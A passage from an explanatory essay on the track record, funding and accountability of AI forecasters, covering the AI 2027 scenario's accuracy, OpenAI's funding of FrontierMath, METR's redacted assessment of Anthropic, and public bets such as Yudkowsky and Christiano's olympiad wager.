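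Some of the misses were large. In the scenario, AI's score on the software benchmark rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. The scenario also valued a leading company at $500 billion in June 2025, which OpenAI reached only in October. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The authors judged most of the scenario's descriptions of AI in 2025 to be on pace, though the race between the leading companies was closer than they had predicted.

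The figure of 65% depends on how they averaged. Averaging all 15 predictions equally gave 75%, and the median was 84%. They preferred to average within each category first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than what AI can do. This choice is reasonable, and it made their own scenario look worse.

An error in the scenario's published graph complicates the grading of its forecast of AI abilities. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph. A reader who relied on the graph in April 2025 therefore had a worse forecast than the one intended.

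Later in 2026, the project put the overall pace at 70 to 90%. It had removed some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which the scenario had done badly, so this figure is not quite comparable with the earlier one. The increase still suggests that reality had been catching up with the scenario.

A pace below 100% does not make the scenario a bad forecast, because its authors thought from the start that events would probably go more slowly than it described.

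### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed a wider range of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and that AI experts had made the same error to a somewhat lesser degree. He found that heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

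Todd, who had taken part in the LEAP panel, also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Three of Todd's formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and the two that missed predicted much slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

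The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one such problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called the prediction "pure fantasy".

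Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

The result depends on which forecasts are checked. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows the loudest public claims about AI. By August, five of its 12 claims had been settled, and only the claim that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included the claims that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

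The site and Todd also judge promises by different rules. Todd thinks people would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. By that standard, a promise that comes true a year late is nearly right, but the site counts it as a failure. The same executive could therefore look impressively accurate under Todd's rule and mostly wrong under the site's.

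### Too early and too late

Errors in such different forecasts are easier to compare as ratios of actual to expected waiting time. If forecasters expect an event in 10 years and it takes 20, the ratio is 2. A ratio below 1 means the event came sooner than expected.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power (1964) | 22 years | More than 62 years | More than 2.8 |
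| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests (1964) | 26 years | At least 56 years | At least 2.2 |
| Eight billion people (1964) | 136 years | 58 years | 0.4 |
| Events of *AI 2027*, at 65% of the predicted pace (2025) | 1 year | About 1.5 years | 1.5 |
| FrontierMath almost solved (Todd, 2025) | About 5 years | About 1 year | 0.2 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (2024) | About 29 years | Under 2 years | Less than 0.1 |

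The table lists some of the more striking cases, so it doesn't show the average error. It does show that recent forecasters have made mistakes as large as any in the 1964 study. The older forecasters mostly expected too much, except about population, while recent AI forecasters have mostly expected too little. The exceptions among recent forecasts are those of the company leaders and, on most measures, *AI 2027*.

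Some of this difference comes from how people chose the questions. The 1964 science panel predicted dates for inventions that its own members had proposed. A check of such a list counts every invention that failed to arrive but leaves out important ones that nobody listed, so it makes forecasters look as if they expected too much. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that their study could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs. A forecast of a benchmark score, by contrast, can be too high or too low.

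The AI questions are also biased, because people tend to forecast benchmarks that companies are working hard to beat and rarely ask about skills that nobody is trying to improve. Todd's review also covers 18 months of unusually fast progress, and a similar review of 18 slower months might have found that most people expected too much.

Hindsight affects the judges as well. A judge in 1980 would have called the 1964 panel's forecast of automated translation a failure, but it looks like an obvious success now that phones can translate. A forecast of 9% also looks foolish once the event has happened, although about one in eleven events given that chance should happen.

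### Whether both were overconfident

Expecting too much and expecting too little can both come from overconfidence. Forecasters are overconfident if events they call nearly certain often fail to happen, or if events they call very unlikely often do happen. Kahn and Wiener seem to have made the first mistake. The tournament's superforecasters may have made the second: they gave three results an average probability of 12%, and all three occurred.

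The case against Kahn and Wiener is stronger because it rests on a complete list of 100 forecasts, even if the probabilities of those forecasts are uncertain. The superforecasters gave exact probabilities, but the case against them rests on three results chosen from a much longer list. The AI researchers' median date for a famous mathematics problem was 2054, but they may also have thought 2026 quite possible, since a median doesn't show how likely they considered earlier dates.

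Many of the misses also share a cause, so they count for less than their number suggests. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. His forecasts were often about halfway between the slow trend and the fast one, which was sensible given the uncertainty but meant that most of them would miss in the same direction, whichever trend continued. Similarly, the 1964 space panel expected a permanent moon base and manned flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, all of which depended on governments continuing to spend heavily on space.

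The evidence suggests that many of the older long-range forecasts were overconfident. It also suggests that recent AI forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and revenue, but in forecasts covering only a few years. Their forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s, which most resemble the ones Kahn, Wiener and the Delphi panels got wrong, cannot be checked yet.

This makes it risky for the council to correct today's forecasts based on the direction of past errors. In 2021, a planner who added years to every AI prediction because human-level AI had failed for decades to arrive on time would have made many forecasts for the next five years worse. A planner who now subtracts years because recent forecasts were too slow would be relying on a much shorter record that contains very little about robots doing housework.

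## Paying for forecasts and protecting their independence

The council can't tell from past errors which way to correct a forecast, but it can still ask whether anyone had a reason to bias it. Suppose a robot manufacturer offers $50,000 for the council's panel. The money could affect the forecast in four ways.

The manufacturer could choose the question, paying to find out what its robots will be able to do rather than whether residents want them. It could affect who does the work, because a forecaster who thinks useful robots are decades away is less likely to apply. It could ask to see the results first and withhold some. And a panellist who believes the answer is 2045 might write 2040, hoping to be hired again. Only this last effect requires a forecaster to misreport a belief, so a panel of honest people can still produce a biased forecast.

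### Contracts, grants and private studies

In 1946 the Army Air Forces, which became the US Air Force a year later, gave Douglas Aircraft a $10 million contract for Project RAND. A research group inside an aircraft company had a conflict of interest when advising on which aircraft to buy. In 1948 RAND became a separate non-profit corporation with financial help from the Ford Foundation, though the Air Force remained its main client.

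RAND's researchers also had their own interest in the idea that experts could forecast. According to Dayé, the atomic bomb undermined the old claims to authority in military affairs, and scientists took the opportunity to claim a role in political and military decisions. A method that turned expert opinion into something like data supported that claim, regardless of who funded it.

The Hudson Institute lived largely on government contracts. According to Muehlhauser, it soon employed at least 80 people, and Kahn continued to consult for the Defense Department. *The Year 2000* collected five years of Hudson's work on the future and gave Kahn a second public career as the leading futurologist. Its bold forecasts were therefore also good advertising, which may have mattered more to an institute with that many salaries to pay than whether predictions such as human hibernation came true on time.

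The Institute for the Future started with a grant from the Ford Foundation and later relied on corporate clients. Gordon's Futures Group sold studies to companies and public agencies. A company that buys a private study can keep its price and conclusions secret, and Sackman found that many Delphi studies were proprietary or otherwise unavailable. If clients release mainly the studies that make them look far-sighted, the published ones will make the method look better than it is.

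Sackman's report is the best counterexample to the idea that funders get the conclusions they want. The Air Force paid for it under a research contract, and RAND, where Delphi was developed, published it. Sackman credits the project to a colleague, Barry Boehm, who was convinced that RAND should have supported an evaluation of Delphi long before. Other colleagues reviewed the draft and argued over it in two "adversary" seminars, and Peter Weiner, who took over responsibility for the project, insisted on a more balanced treatment. Sackman wrote that the final judgement was his alone and that he had been free to reach it.

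One case can't show that RAND's researchers were usually this free. By 1974 Helmer and Gordon had left, so RAND had less to lose from an attack on Delphi. The Air Force also had good reason to want the truth, because it used forecasts and would suffer from bad ones. The robot manufacturer's position differs because the forecast is about its own product, and an early date would help sales.

### Who pays for AI forecasts

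Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has been the largest funder of AI forecasting. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it gave Metaculus $5.5 million. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has supported smaller groups, including AI Impacts and the AI Futures Project.

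| Organisation | Main sources of income |
|---|---|
| Metaculus | Grants, and fees from organisations that sponsor tournaments |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Grants, chiefly from Coefficient Giving |
| Epoch AI | Grants, and commissioned work, some of it for AI companies |
| AI Impacts | Grants and donations |
| AI Futures Project | Grants and donations |
| RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology | Income from operations, and philanthropic gifts and grants |

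Governments also pay for some forecasting, as IARPA did for the tournament that produced the superforecasters. Good Judgment sells its forecasts to clients. Kalshi and Polymarket charge fees on trades, so they have a reason to list questions that resolve soon and that many people want to bet on. They have less reason to list a question about care homes in 2040, which few people would bet on and which would take years to resolve.

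Sarma and colleagues state that RAND's AI centre started their review on its own initiative and publishes a full list of its donors, and that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. This assurance about findings is useful, but it can't prevent donors from affecting a field by deciding which centres exist and what subjects they study.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Todd and the respondents to AI Digest's survey forecast scores on FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in November 2024. Few people knew at the time that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 questions and owns them.

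Epoch had not disclosed this arrangement to the mathematicians who wrote the questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, they had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed only Epoch would use their work.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. A forum user called bruce pointed out in *bruce's shortform* that a version of Epoch's paper dated the same day thanked OpenAI for its support. The arrangement became widely known in January through an online discussion, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. One reader advised him to get that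 in writing and offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open about the partnership, especially with the mathematicians.

OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide the development of o3. Epoch's project lead believed the reported score was accurate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on a set of questions that OpenAI had not seen. That set did not exist yet, although some of Epoch's earlier statements had suggested that it did.

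A company can gain from seeing a test even if it doesn't train on it. Suppose it has ten versions of a model, each able to solve 20% of problems of this kind, and it tries all ten on 250 questions. Their scores will differ by a few points through luck alone, and the highest will be about 24% on average. If the company announces that score, it overstates the model's ability by about four points, even though the model did get that score on the test.

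Epoch has since disclosed who owns the questions and set aside 50 whose solutions OpenAI does not have. These allow only a rough independent check. A model that can solve 25% of such questions would score between about 13% and 37% on a random set of 50 in roughly 19 tests out of 20. The check would detect a doubled score from a company that had trained on the answers, but would probably miss a gain of four percentage points.

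The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. This version was a different model, probably used less computing power per problem, and faced a different selection of questions, so its score is not good evidence of cheating. But AI Digest's survey used 24% as the starting value for this benchmark, and a forecaster who had started from 10% might well have given a lower figure for the end of the year.

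Companies can also influence benchmarks they don't pay for. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard. That version differed substantially from the one Meta released, so users could learn little from its ranking about the model they could get.

### METR inside Anthropic

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, whereas METR says it took no money from Anthropic for its 2026 assessment of the company. METR still depended on Anthropic for almost everything else. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research, which matters a great deal for timelines, and the companies hold the best data on this. Much of the public evidence, as Sarma and colleagues note, consists of self-reports by the companies' researchers, who have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution.

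Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the work, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

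METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The public evidence for the doubling comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
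| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same data under other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

At 1.4 times the old pace, a year of work produces about 17 months of progress, and at twice the pace it produces 24. METR explained the lower figure by saying that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

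A reader can't settle this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared without much of its evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. It cut estimates of algorithmic progress, along with details of bottlenecks and of its own forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

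This explanation is plausible, and METR had some protection. It could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and, more usefully for readers, whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a staff member, explained that the redactions had not affected its conclusions. In the Anthropic assessment, the redactions covered most of the best evidence, so readers have to trust METR's judgement much more.

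Anthropic also affected which questions METR answered. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing bad news, but outsiders still don't know how the computing power was divided.

METR disclosed two further conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator in that position has a reason to soften its criticism even if nobody threatens it.

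### How independent METR is

Before the assessment came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company host outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and named METR as an example. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic for this, and that the company can take back any powers METR has. METR had said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who normally may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

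In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and office space but kept the authority to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can therefore see more, but it is still as dependent on Anthropic's permission as before.

METR's findings are some evidence on the other side. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But it also concluded that those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, an awkward finding to publish about METR's host. An earlier METR experiment, in 2025, had also disappointed AI companies. Experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools, although they believed they had been 20% faster.

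*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, which makes it less likely that they were looking for it. Their surprise offers little reassurance about the redactions, though, because a company that wanted to look impressive would have been happy to show them evidence of rapid progress.

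Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get a report at all, and suggests that Congress ask to see the full version. That is a sensible remedy, since Congress can demand documents and does not depend on the company's goodwill. It would also let someone check METR's judgement without revealing Anthropic's methods to its competitors.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions "be independent of the organizations whose futures they are predicting" and that several kinds of institution, including universities, governments and international partnerships, do the checking. Yet they name METR and Epoch AI among the organisations that already do some independent evaluation. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and acknowledges that companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for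 free. Read strictly, the recommendation would exclude both METR and Epoch AI. Forecasters can turn down a company's money fairly easily, but they would often know much less without its data.

### A few funders and one community

The philanthropists Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021 and have long worried that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Critics make the broader charge that forecasters paid by the two men have reason to share that worry and to predict that such AI will come soon.

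Bass (2026) makes a harsh version of this argument in a social media post. By Bass's figures, Moskovitz's foundation held Anthropic shares worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Bass concludes that organisations funded from this wealth, directly or indirectly, can't risk harming Anthropic, and that METR is in effect paid by Anthropic.

The figures are Bass's own, and "payroll" is an exaggeration even if they are right, because the money would reach METR only through other organisations. The argument is also too flexible, because a critic can call a report of fast progress advertising for Anthropic's products and a report of slow progress or low risk an attempt to shield the company from regulators. To show bias, a critic should say in advance which finding would count against the charge.

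A milder version of the charge is more convincing because it doesn't accuse anyone of bending their views. Suppose ten equally honest forecasters expect AGI in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2038, 2042, 2050, 2060, 2080 and 2100. Their median is 2040. If a funder supports only the five who think the matter most urgent, and these are the five with the earliest dates, the published median is 2032. The same selection may happen without the funder, because someone who expects AGI in 2100 has little reason to spend a career forecasting it.

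People also move between these organisations. Cotra, for example, moved from Open Philanthropy to METR. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, later joined Anthropic. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. If so, agreement between two organisations with the same funder and overlapping social networks deserves less weight than agreement between unconnected ones.

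Defenders of the field can reply that its methods are public. The AI Futures Project published its model's code, which let a critic with no connection to its funders find the errors in it. This reply works well for models but less well for a forecaster's judgement, which nobody can rerun. It also doesn't address how funding affects which forecasters are hired.

They can also point out that people with the same funder disagree. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament thought AI much less likely to cause human extinction than many people at Open Philanthropy did. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave one of two $50,000 first prizes in an essay contest to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish for their argument that interest rates showed no sign of transformative AI. It also published Muehlhauser's critical review of *The Year 2000*. A funder that wanted only alarm would probably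 not have paid for this work. These examples show that disagreement is possible, but they can't show whether the range of views is as wide as it would be with other funders.

The last reply to concerns about concentrated funding is that hardly anyone else would pay for these forecasts. Companies rarely want to publish forecasts about AGI, and few people buy subscriptions to forecasts about 2050. This explains why funding is concentrated, but the concentration can still do harm. Sarma and colleagues would like American science and defence agencies to fund a wider range of methods and bring in experts such as historians and econometricians. Government funders would have their own preferences, as they did at RAND, but forecasters with different funders would at least be less likely to share the same blind spots.

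### Investing on a forecast

Some forecasters also stake their careers or other people's money on their predictions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He then started an investment fund based on that view, and by summer 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Besiroglu, who had spoken for Epoch about FrontierMath, left with two colleagues in spring 2025 to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

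As with Hanson's bets, investing on a forecast is a sign that its author means it. But an investor can gain from a forecast before anyone knows whether it is true. If an essay persuades readers that AGI is close, shares in chip makers may rise, and an author who owns them can sell long before 2027. Fund managers also usually charge an annual fee however the fund performs. An author who bets in a prediction market and then publishes can profit in a similar way, but share markets are much larger.

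American rules require stock analysts to disclose whether they own the shares they write about. No similar rule covers most people who publish AI timelines, so readers depend on voluntary disclosure.

Money can also give people a reason to keep quiet. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. His refusal is good evidence of his sincerity, but it doesn't make his forecasts more accurate. Departing employees who did sign are a greater concern, because readers can't tell what they would otherwise have said.

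### Questions about a forecast's funding

The council could accept the manufacturer's $50,000 if it chose the questions and the panel first, kept the right to publish everything, and named the manufacturer on the first page. For a forecast that somebody else has paid for, it should ask:

- Who paid for the forecast, and did the people who worked on it know?
- Does the payer need an accurate answer, or would it benefit from a particular one?
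- Who chose the question, and did anyone drop a question along the way?
- Would a person with the opposite view have been likely to apply for this work, and to get it?
- Who supplied the data, and could they refuse access next time?
- Who could remove or delay results, and do the conclusions depend on anything they removed?
- Do the forecasters own shares, run a company or hope for a job that would benefit if readers believed them?
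- If several forecasts agree, how many different funders and sources of data lie behind them?

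## Holding forecasters to account

Suppose the council trusts a forecast that household robots will be common by 2032, ends its contract for home visits, and finds in 2033 that hardly any homes have one. A councillor might complain that the date was wrong. An auditor might complain that the researcher had ignored the care manager's reasons, which would have been a fault even if the date had been right. A resident who lost her only regular visitor might complain that nobody had asked her.

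Each complaint is about a different kind of accountability. Forecasters are accountable for accuracy when somebody compares their forecasts with events and the result matters to them. They are accountable for method when outsiders can inspect how they reached a forecast and get replies to objections. They are accountable to the people affected when those people have some say in which questions forecasters ask and what officials do with the answers. One kind does not guarantee another, since a lucky guesser can have a good record without a method, and a very accurate forecaster who works for a robot manufacturer may have no obligation to the council's residents.

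### A forecast that belonged to nobody

Sackman described Delphi as "circular buck-passing". The director could say that the forecast was the panel's opinion, not his own. Panellists could blame the others for any finding they disliked, because the answers were anonymous. The client could say that he had only bought the study. Sackman thought directors were responsible for flaws in the method and for overselling the results, panellists for lending Delphi their reputations, and clients for paying for such studies and taking the forecasts at face value.

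Delphi was attractive to panellists, who joined a circle of eminent experts and risked no blame. Even when readers knew who was on a panel, as they did with Asimov and Clarke in 1964, they could not tell which dates those people had given. Delphi also took little work for the researchers who ran it. Joseph Martino's planning figure was two professional hours per panellist per questionnaire.

Anonymity can make panellists more candid. An engineer at an appliance company may believe that its robot is ten years from working, but will say so only if her employer can't find out. This justifies hiding her name from her employer and the other panellists, but the director could still keep a record by storing each person's answers under a code, scoring them as events happen, and publishing the scores without names. Tournaments later did much the same with pseudonyms.

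Consultants had other reasons for not checking their forecasts. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009), Andy Hines admits that when clients ask futurists about their accuracy, they often change the subject at first. He explains that forecasts are usually meant to make clients consider a range of possibilities, and that many are confidential because they belong to the client. Old forecasts also become obsolete as conditions change, so futurists have little incentive to revisit them. And clients act, or fail to act, at about the time they receive a forecast, so in a sense it no longer matters how it turns out.

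The point about confidentiality is fair, though a futurist could still publish an overall score. The last point is weaker, because a client who built a factory because of a forecast has good reason to care whether it was right, and so does the futurist's next client.

Hines did later check some forecasts. In 1997 he, Joseph Coates and John Mahaffie had published 107 forecasts about the world in 2025. They came from a three-year project for 18 large organisations that insisted on the team's best guess. One was that energy use per person in the advanced nations would be 66% of its 1990 level. In 2009 Hines wrote that this would not happen if present trends continued, but he graded it "on track" because people were becoming more aware of limits. By 2025 energy use per person had not fallen by close to a third.

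Hines later put his team's accuracy at about 67%, and reported that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his own predictions. Hines was deliberately strict when he graded Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, and he got 49%, close to Albright's figure. The lists differ, so this is only weak evidence that people grade their own forecasts more generously, but the energy example shows how easily they can do so.

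Futurists also argued that the purpose of forecasts is to help people choose. Helmer wrote in 1967, in a passage the historian Seefried quotes, that there are many possible futures, with probabilities that can be "estimated and, to some extent, manipulated". On this view, a wrong forecast may be a success, as when a famine warning leads governments to send food and nobody starves. But the forecaster is still accountable for whether the danger was real and whether the warning pointed to a choice that mattered. Without that test, forecasters could take credit for the forecasts that come true and excuse the others as thought-provoking, and no outcome would count as a failure.

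### Who answers for AI forecasts

AI forecasters vary a good deal in what they answer for.

| Forecasters | Accuracy | Method | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panellists | Hardly ever | The director described the procedure, but seldom the reasoning | No say |
| Respondents to AI surveys | Only as a group | Surveyors publish the questions and calculations, but respondents rarely give reasons | No say |
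| Superforecasters | Yes, on questions that resolve soon | Partly, through written explanations | No say |
| Market traders | Yes, with money | None needed | Can trade if they have money to risk |
| Authors of scenarios and timeline models | By name, though they often grade themselves | Published code and replies to critics | Can comment |
| Company leaders | Rarely | Seldom explained | Mostly through shareholders and regulators |

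Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have the most detailed public record of their forecasts. Lifland and colleagues list Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI back to 2018 and Lifland's back to 2021, mostly with links to the original statements. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The oldest figures are reconstructions. The 2070 date, for example, comes from a forecast of a 30% chance by 2040. Even so, no such record exists for any member of the 1964 panels.

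A record like this allows a rough check on a forecaster before AGI arrives. If a reader can guess which way a forecaster will move next, the forecaster should have moved already. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way about one time in 16. He may have been too slow to respond to evidence, or the period may have brought one surprise after another. His next two moves were to later dates.

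Other forecasters have begun to grade themselves in public. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and publishes a verdict on each a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo goes back over an essay he wrote in 2021. When Todd reviewed his forecasts, he explained that one of his mistakes was to let low benchmark scores mislead him about how much was left to do, because on many benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

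*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has a simple design that makes it easier to grade. For each of five subjects, such as video games and mathematics, it names one task that AI has about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If the forecasts are well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Two AI models, Fable and Sol, did much of the August grading. This saves work, but a person should check the verdicts, because an AI model might overestimate what AI can do.

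Self-grading works better when other people can object. After the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 part of *AI 2027*, a reader commented that the authors had counted a prediction of "frequently" updated models as accurate, though they had never said how often that meant. The reader would have given it a B or B-minus.

Forecasters who also act as judges have a conflict of interest. Lifland (2026), in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, explains that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for AI Digest's 2025 survey because he decided how questions resolved and helped choose the scoring method. Three of his colleagues let the organisers show their names and came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Anonymity made sense for Lifland, since he could gain no public credit from a decision in his own favour. But with an outside judge, he could have put his name to his forecasts. Optional anonymity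 also lets respondents withhold their names when they expect to do badly.

### Answering for method

Publishing code has most clearly improved accountability for method. A physicist with no connection to the AI Futures Project was able to run its first timeline model, find errors and get a reply, which nobody could have done with a Delphi median. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also acknowledges that the forecasters may have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed, a weakness no reader could have found in the code. They tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of the simplified uplift model before setting his figures.

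Outsiders may be able to check a calculation but not its inputs. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and turned into an audit of the public evidence. Records of what systems could do seldom came with records of the computing power used to build them. Benchmarks sometimes changed scale between versions, and many of the observations depended on a few sources. Forecasters can therefore lack the data they need to forecast a question well, even when it has excellent resolution criteria.

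Company leaders are held to account the least, although their forecasts probably reach the most people. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) collects several of these forecasts. In 2011 DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In January 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman asserted that his company knew how to build it, and in June Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it "will begin to happen in 2030". Legg's forecast has a date and a probability, so it can count for or against him. Hassabis also gave a date, but it is hard to say what would count as AGI beginning to happen.

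People outside the companies can at least keep a list of predictions. *2025 in AI predictions* records what named people claimed that year. The journalist Kevin Roose expected one or more companies to claim by about 2027 that they had created AGI, and anyone will be able to check whether they do. No event will clearly prove or disprove the physicist Anthony Aguirre's claim that humanity had a year or two left to decide whether to replace itself with machines.

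### A bet on school mathematics

Two forecasters who disagree can also agree in advance on what would count against each of them. In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued at length about whether AI would advance fairly smoothly, as Christiano expected, or in sudden jumps. They looked for a question on which their predictions differed and which would be resolved within a few years. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which the world's best school pupils try to solve six problems.

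The question was whether an AI system built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal in it. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. He published the terms in February 2022, and the two men staked their reputations rather than money.

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly enough for gold. Neither solved the sixth and hardest problem. Yudkowsky won the main bet, and Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem was correct.

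The result is only modest evidence about whose forecasts to trust. If we take Christiano's figure as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, a reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on this kind of question. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, and the reader's opinion would hardly have changed. But both men thought a gold medal unlikely, and the bet did not test their views on whether AI will be dangerous, which was why they cared about the speed of progress.

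Bets for money also carry a penalty for being wrong. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Some of the tasks, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer prize, depend on taste, so they agreed that a panel of judges would decide.

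Public bets are a good way to make two people state exactly where they differ, but they are poor evidence for judging a whole field. Bettors choose their own opponents and questions, and each bet produces only one outcome.

### What still escapes

Many AI forecasts resolve too late for the forecasters to be held to account. The respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave an even chance of full automation of labour by 2116, when almost none of them will be alive. Anyone who wants to hold them to account has to use shorter-term forecasts, which may test a different skill.

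Revisions can also obscure what a forecast originally claimed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the AI Futures Project had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The project's supplementary materials had implied that they did, while some of its forecasters were assuming that they did not. The project decided to base its dates from then on on the fastest technically feasible progress, and edited the older materials to match.

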